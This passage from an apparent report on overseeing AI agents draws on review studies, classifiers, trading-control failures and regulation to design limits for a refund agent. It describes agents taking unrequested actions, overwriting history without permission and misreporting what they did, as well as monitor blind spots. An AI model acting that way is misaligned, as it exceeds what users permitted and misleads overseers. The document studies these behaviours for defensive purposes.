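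In the more recent *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a question could make reviewers think harder. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

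Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. Combining it with the "what if" question seemed to bring no benefit and may have been harmful. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so the review screen a company's staff like best may not be the one that most reduces overreliance. These were writing tasks, so it is less certain that asking about assumptions would help someone checking 180 payments.

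Other studies looked at finished runs. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each. In the first, participants used the agent for tasks such as comparing the cost of annual and daily tickets to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

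The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which the researchers call a specification. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The study used different tasks for each design, which may account for some of the gap.

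The third study compared an improved specification, linked to the agent's actions, with the standard display. Participants judged 77 percent of the answers correctly with the new design and 73 percent without it, a difference of only two answers out of 48. They were faster at correctly identifying wrong answers with the new design (230 seconds against 271), but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence.

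In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants who saw a finished run as a workflow diagram remembered more of its main steps than those who saw a chat log. The diagram helped more clearly when the error was in the structure of the run. It helped less when the agent treated a fictional place as a real European location, because the steps looked normal. A wrong customer in the refund plan would be the same kind of error.

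### What the reviewer should see

These studies support some parts of a review screen better than others. Experimental evidence supports asking about assumptions. In the Magentic-UI studies, participants asked to see what had changed since the previous plan, and some liked that the specification told them what the agent had failed to find. The case for putting irreversible steps first is an inference from the testers' declining attention. If people become less careful as they go, they should see the most dangerous items early.

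Applied to the refund plan, the screen might contain:

| What to present | In the refund plan | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps that can't be undone** | 180 refunds, then 180 emails | An action nobody asked for, such as issuing vouchers |
| **Totals** | $5,400 in refunds, with none above $60 | A list that is far too long, or a plan to refund both charges |
| **Targets by name** | Each customer's name and invoice number, both charges, and the amount to refund | A customer who really placed two orders |
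| **Assumptions** | Two charges with the same invoice number and amount are duplicates. The billing records include refunds made by phone | A mistake that affects the whole list |
| **What the plan leaves out** | Customers with two charges who won't get a refund, and why | Customers to whom the company still owes money |
| **Changes since the last version** | New wording in the email, with the same accounts and amounts | A change made after the first review |

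As with amendments, a program should build this screen from the plan itself, including the exact tool inputs. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it performed. Names matter for a similar reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

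Even with a good screen, few managers will check all 180 customers carefully. Suppose a manager compares 20 randomly chosen accounts with the original orders. If 18 of the 180 are wrong, the sample has an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 11 percent. Sampling is a good way to find a faulty rule that affects many customers, but a program should look for individual exceptions, such as an account with two delivery addresses.

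The manager also needs more choices than "accept" and "reject". Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted the option to propose an alternative. In the refund run, the manager might approve refunds for 175 customers and hold back five for investigation. People often damaged good plans in the experiment by He and colleagues, so any edited plan should go through the same automatic checks as the original.

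Before approving, the manager could also answer the question "What must be true for these charges to be duplicates?" This is close to the exercise that worked for Ghosh and colleagues. The company could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally adding a false account to a practice plan, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. The practice plan should have no connection to real payments, in case the reviewer misses the false account.

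### Whether automated checks should replace prompts

The main argument for replacing prompts is that reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer and finds that sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe. The researchers didn't test this on real people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose one of 180 refund prompts is wrong, and the manager has a 17 percent chance of catching it if it is among the first 50 and a 5 percent chance if it comes later. Overall, the manager has about an 8 percent chance of catching it. A program that picked only ten payments for the manager to check would do about as well if it included the wrong one half the time.

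An independent study is less favorable to the idea. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants used one of three designs:

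| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user sets four rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

These reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only a few prompts, each with a plain description of the action, and the unrequested actions may have been easier to judge than a dangerous command. The results come from a short simulation by a single researcher, and assignment to the third group was only partly random. That group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the system asked them about.

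In the second design, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46 percent of them anyway. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Most of the necessary actions went ahead when people made the decision.

Automated classifiers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier account, its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond the user's instructions, and wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

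The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls, so neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in the results can influence its decision. But it can't always distinguish a target the agent found in a real record from one the agent made up. If the refund agent had read its list of customers from a file, the classifier couldn't have distinguished the 181st customer from the other 180.

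Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its tester study suggests that this will help only if the requests they see are few and clear. The company issuing refunds can meet that condition by having a manager approve the list of refunds once and an executor check every payment against it. The plan names each account and amount, so the executor doesn't have to guess what the manager approved.

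The manager would then see a prompt only for exceptions, such as an account that a worker has set aside. The plan leaves only the wording of the apology to the model, and a classifier could be useful there. It could hold back an email that promises a customer more money, which comparing accounts and amounts would miss.

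## Setting and recording limits before deployment

Nobody has required the refund company to write down its agent's limits. US and EU law does require firms that trade shares by computer to set limits before their software sends an order. Some firms have broken those rules, and their failures are good evidence of what written limits can and can't do. Far fewer duties apply to AI agents. The clearest is to be able to stop a system, which is different from stating in advance when it will stop.

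### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had asked for. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a stop condition that had been broken for seven years. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

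The program took each customer's order (the "parent") and split it into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It failed in four steps:

1. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which now had no working stop.
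3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On August 1, customers' orders reached the eighth server with the switch on. Power Peg started up and sent child orders continuously.

Knight made 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

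Many of the unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit. The trades exceeded it, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because another of its trading groups had one for some of its strategies.

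From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The attempted repair made things worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, so the old code ran on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The refund company's procedure should be to press "stop" before looking for the cause.

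A programmer tidying the code could break the refund agent's counter in the same way by moving it into the step that reads a batch. The counter would then count four batches instead of 180 payments, and the ceiling of 200 refunds would never take effect. The written declaration would still be correct, so the company should repeat its fault tests after every change to the harness.

### What the trading rules require

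Knight was already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, which dates from 2010. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with direct access to an exchange must:

- reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set in advance, both for each customer and for the whole firm
- reject orders whose price or size is out of range, and orders that look like duplicates
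- keep these financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control
- keep a written description of its controls
- review the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply

The rule requires hard enforcement, meaning a broker must reject any order that would breach a limit. Knight's monitoring screen could only show a breach after the trade.

Knight's paperwork had also failed. Its written description left out one of the firm's largest sources of orders and, until July 2012, a trading desk that had been making erroneous trades for months. Reviewers had to fill in the document before they could evaluate any controls. When Knight first checked its compliance, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned. A company writing a declaration should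 therefore start from the harm each tool could do, because a list of existing limits doesn't show which ones are missing.

The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), now numbered 2017/589, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK has kept its own version, which appears in the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Most of the EU requirements have a close equivalent in the refund run:

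| What a trading firm must do | Article | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system away from live trading, and have a designated person authorize its use | 5, 7 | Tests on invented accounts, then a manager's approval |
| Set limits before deployment on the price, value and number of orders, the number of financial instruments and trading venues, and the size of positions | 8 | The ceilings on refunds |
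| Count every order toward the limits as soon as it goes out | 15(2) | Reserving money before each payment |
| Disable the system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on | 15(3) | Ending the run at the request for a 201st refund |
| Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | 12 | The "stop" button |
| Record when each software change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it | 5(7) | The declaration's version history |

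Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm can't cancel a completed trade, just as the refund company can't recall a payment. Articles 8 and 15(3) also require the firm to set limits in advance. The cap on repeated executions would have been well suited to Knight's fault if Knight had applied it to child orders.

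The regulation also allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, if the risk management staff verify it and a designated person authorizes it. The exception must be temporary and apply to one specific trade. The refund company could treat a legitimate $75 refund the same way, approving that one payment and keeping the $60 ceiling for all other refunds.

Neither set of rules specifies what a firm's limits should be, so a firm can have all the required types of control and still set its limits too high to be useful.

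### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Ten years after Knight's failure, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

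| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Blocked by hard limits on single stocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |
| Still available to sell at that point | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped $411 billion, or 93 percent of the order. The selling program also worked slowly because it was spreading the sales over the day. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares briefly fell just over 4 percent.

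The London desk lacked the most important limit, a hard limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, but 349 orders just under that limit could add up to almost $698 billion.

Citigroup relied on warnings to cover the gap. A pop-up listed 711 of them, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override every soft warning at once. One warning concerned the basket's total value but couldn't display it because a data feed was down. The same fault made another field show 58 million with a minus sign, similar to the number the trader expected. A second pop-up showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

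If the system can't get the data it needs to check a limit, it should refuse the action. For the refund agent, this means the executor makes no payments when it can't read the running total.

Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for over two years. The FCA found that the lower limit would have suspended more of the orders. Citigroup restored the 5 percent limit four days after the incident.

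People monitoring the trades didn't help much either. The team that normally watched them was away, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

Citigroup then added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The basket limit would have blocked the $444 billion order, but it is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A trading desk may need a limit that high because its orders vary widely in size. The refund company knows its expected total, so it can set a limit only 11 percent above that total.

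### Whether limits set in advance work

The two cases suggest that automatic limits help a lot when they are set at sensible levels. Citigroup's loss was about a tenth of Knight's, even though its initial error was much larger. But the faults were different, and Citigroup's slow selling program also helped limit its loss. Public cases also come from failures, so they can't show how many errors the controls stop on ordinary days.

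In 2022, six years after the Commission adopted the regulation, there was a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries. After the crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed firms' trading controls in 2024. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

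Penalties don't seem to guarantee compliance. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the US rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3 percent of what the fault had already cost it. Citigroup's penalties were larger than its loss. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

ESMA's briefing is advice, but much of it would suit an agent's declaration. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a limit by splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA expects firms to limit both parent and child orders, and to check the running total of child orders in case the program gets stuck in a loop. This is another example of bound coverage, and a running-total check would have caught Knight's fault.

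Firms must retest after any "material change". ESMA's examples include changing a threshold or an alert, replacing a data feed, and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For the refund agent, a new language model or a rewritten prompt should count as a material change, even if every number in the declaration stays the same.

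### What the law requires of AI agents

The trading rules apply to an AI system that trades, but not to an agent that pays refunds, books travel or edits code. ESMA considers a trading system algorithmic even if a person authorizes each order.

The EU's AI Act is the nearest general law. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. This includes being able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The high-risk category includes uses such as screening job and loan applicants. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is currently outside this category. A refund agent like the one described here probably is too.

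The duty isn't in force yet, even for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

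Article 14 also leaves out much of what a declaration contains. A company can provide a stop button without stating when the system will stop by itself, how much it may spend or who should press the button. Other articles require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and keep technical documentation, but a company still has to choose its own ceiling, like the refund company's $6,000.

Official guidance on agents comes closer to a declaration, but it is voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment and to decide which actions need a person's approval. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. That initiative can influence what companies do later, but it doesn't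 require the refund company to do anything now.

Buyers can't count on developers to fill the gap. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed public information about 30 agent products, found no published internal safety test results for most of them. A company that buys an agent should ask the developer for the agent's default limits in writing and then test them. Under the EU trading regulation, a firm remains fully responsible for software it buys, and the same rule would be sensible for the refund company.

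### Keeping the declaration and the settings the same

If the company writes its limits in a document and an engineer types them into the executor, the two will eventually differ. Someone might raise the ceiling to $8,000 for a busy week and forget to update the document. To prevent this, the company can keep the declaration in one file and have a program generate the executor's settings from it. One entry might look like this:

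```
total_refunded:
  ceiling: 6000
  unit: USD
  counts: money spent and money reserved
  at_limit: end the run
  owner: billing manager
  expires: 2026-10-26
```

A change would then go through five steps:

1. An employee edits the file. Version control, the software programmers use to track changes, records who changed what and when.
2. The owner of the limit approves the new version.
3. A program generates the executor's settings, the manager's review screen and the tests from the file.
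4. Every server reports the version of its code and settings. If any of them differs from the approved version, the executor refuses to start.
5. The log records the version number beside each payment.

The fourth step would have exposed Knight's eighth server before the market opened. It also makes undoing a change safer, because the company goes back to a complete earlier version that it has tested. Knight instead removed the new code without checking what would run in its place.

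The agent must not be able to edit the file or the program that reads it. The fault tests are still necessary because generated settings guarantee only that the executor has the right number, not that it counts in the right place.

### An owner and an expiry date for each limit

Each limit needs one named owner who can explain the number and approve changes to it. At Citigroup, the desk that loosened the price control never revisited it. The owner also shouldn't benefit from a looser limit. For example, if the support team's bonus depends on how quickly it closes complaints, its manager shouldn't control the refund ceiling. The EU regulation separates traders from risk and compliance staff for a similar reason.

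An expiry date forces someone to review the limit. If Citigroup's 15 percent setting had expired after 90 days, the firm would have had to renew it in June 2020 or go back to 5 percent. The declaration should specify what happens on the expiry date, because having no limit is worse than having an old one. A temporary increase can revert to the previous value. For any other limit, the executor can refuse to start until the owner renews it. The executor should check expiry dates when a run starts or resumes, so that no limit expires halfway through a payment.

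Frequent renewals, like frequent approval prompts, can become a formality. The company can reduce this risk by showing the owner how close recent runs came to the limit. If runs have never used more than $2,000 of a $6,000 limit, the owner has a good reason to lower it.

### Starting with small quotas

When a trading firm introduces an algorithm, the EU regulation's preamble recommends "cautious limits" and closer monitoring, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. The refund company can do the same by adding two larger stages after the trial batch of five customers described in the section on testing:

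| Stage | New customers | Refunds allowed so far | Money allowed so far | Expected model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. One worker** | 5 | 5 | $300 | 12 |
| **2. Four workers** | 20 | 25 | $1,500 | 48 |
| **3. The rest** | 155 | 200 | $6,000 | 318 |

The run pauses after each stage until the billing manager has compared the payment records with the list. The counters carry over between stages, so the whole run can't exceed the original ceilings. Restarting the workers raises the expected number of calls from 368 to 378, which leaves 22 for retries.

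The second stage is the first live test of several workers sharing a budget. Even if they were independent, 25 correct refunds would rule out only error rates above about 11 percent, so the hard limits stay in place for the third stage.

If the company used the agent every month, it could raise the quotas gradually, for example after three runs in which the payment records matched the plan and no limit ended the run early. A person should approve each increase, but any employee who sees a problem should be able to lower a quota or stop the agent immediately. After a material change, the agent should go back to the first stage. Otherwise, a new model would start with quotas based on the old model's runs.

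### The complete refund declaration

The declaration below combines the plan, quotas and stop conditions with the owners, stages and expiry date. The job is a single run, so one expiry date covers all the limits. A real declaration would name people instead of job titles.

| Item | What the company declares | What applies it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Version 3, approved October 12, 2026 | Executor, which runs no other version | Billing manager |
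| **Accounts** | The 180 on the attached list | Executor | Billing manager |
| **Assumptions** | Two charges with the same invoice number and amount are duplicates. The billing records include refunds made by phone | Billing manager, who compares 20 random accounts with the original orders before approving | Billing manager |
| **Tools** | Billing lookup, refund and email, and no others | Executor, which alone holds the passwords | Engineering lead |
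| **Refund step** | The later charge on each account, in full, once | Executor, with a unique key for each refund | Billing manager |
| **Precondition** | Both charges have the same invoice number and amount, and neither has had a refund | Executor, at the moment of payment | Billing manager |
| **If the precondition fails** | The worker sets the account aside for a person | Executor, which reports it | Billing manager |
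| **Email step** | One email per refunded customer, after the refund, to the address on the account. No more than 180 in total | Executor | Support manager |
| **Choice left to the model** | The wording of the apology | A classifier, which holds back any promise of more money | Support manager |
| **Single refund** | $60. The executor refuses anything larger and the run continues | Executor | Billing manager |
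| **Total refunded** | $6,000, including money reserved. The run ends if the next refund would exceed it | Shared counter | Billing manager |
| **Number of refunds** | 200. The run ends at the request for the 201st | Shared counter | Billing manager |
| **Model calls** | 400, including helpers and retries. The run ends when a worker needs the 401st | Shared counter | Engineering lead |
| **Time** | Two hours of activity, not counting pauses. The run then ends | Separate timer | Engineering lead |
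| **No progress** | The run ends if any worker makes five calls in a row without moving an account forward | Executor | Engineering lead |
| **Unrecoverable error** | The run ends if the billing system rejects the password, the executor can't read its counters or write to its log, or the payment service reports a different amount from the one requested | Executor | Engineering lead |
| **Cancellation** | The run ends when a billing manager presses "stop" | Executor, before every action | Billing manager |
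| **Success** | The run ends when every account has its refund or is set aside, there are no other refunds, and every refunded customer has had one email | A program that reads the payment records and email log | Billing manager |
| **Alert** | A message to the billing manager if the run is likely to reach a quota before its last account | Executor | Engineering lead |
| **Stages** | 5 customers, then 20, then 155, with a pause after each stage | Executor, until the billing manager releases the next stage | Billing manager |
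| **After a stop** | Start nothing new, wait for payments in progress, save the log and counters, withdraw the workers' access, and tell the billing manager | Executor | Engineering lead |
| **Changes to the plan** | A new tool, a new account, a higher quota or a removed precondition needs approval. The plan overrides anything the agent reads | Executor, which compares the versions | Billing manager |
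| **Expiry** | October 26, 2026, for every limit | Executor, which won't start or resume a run after that date | Billing manager |
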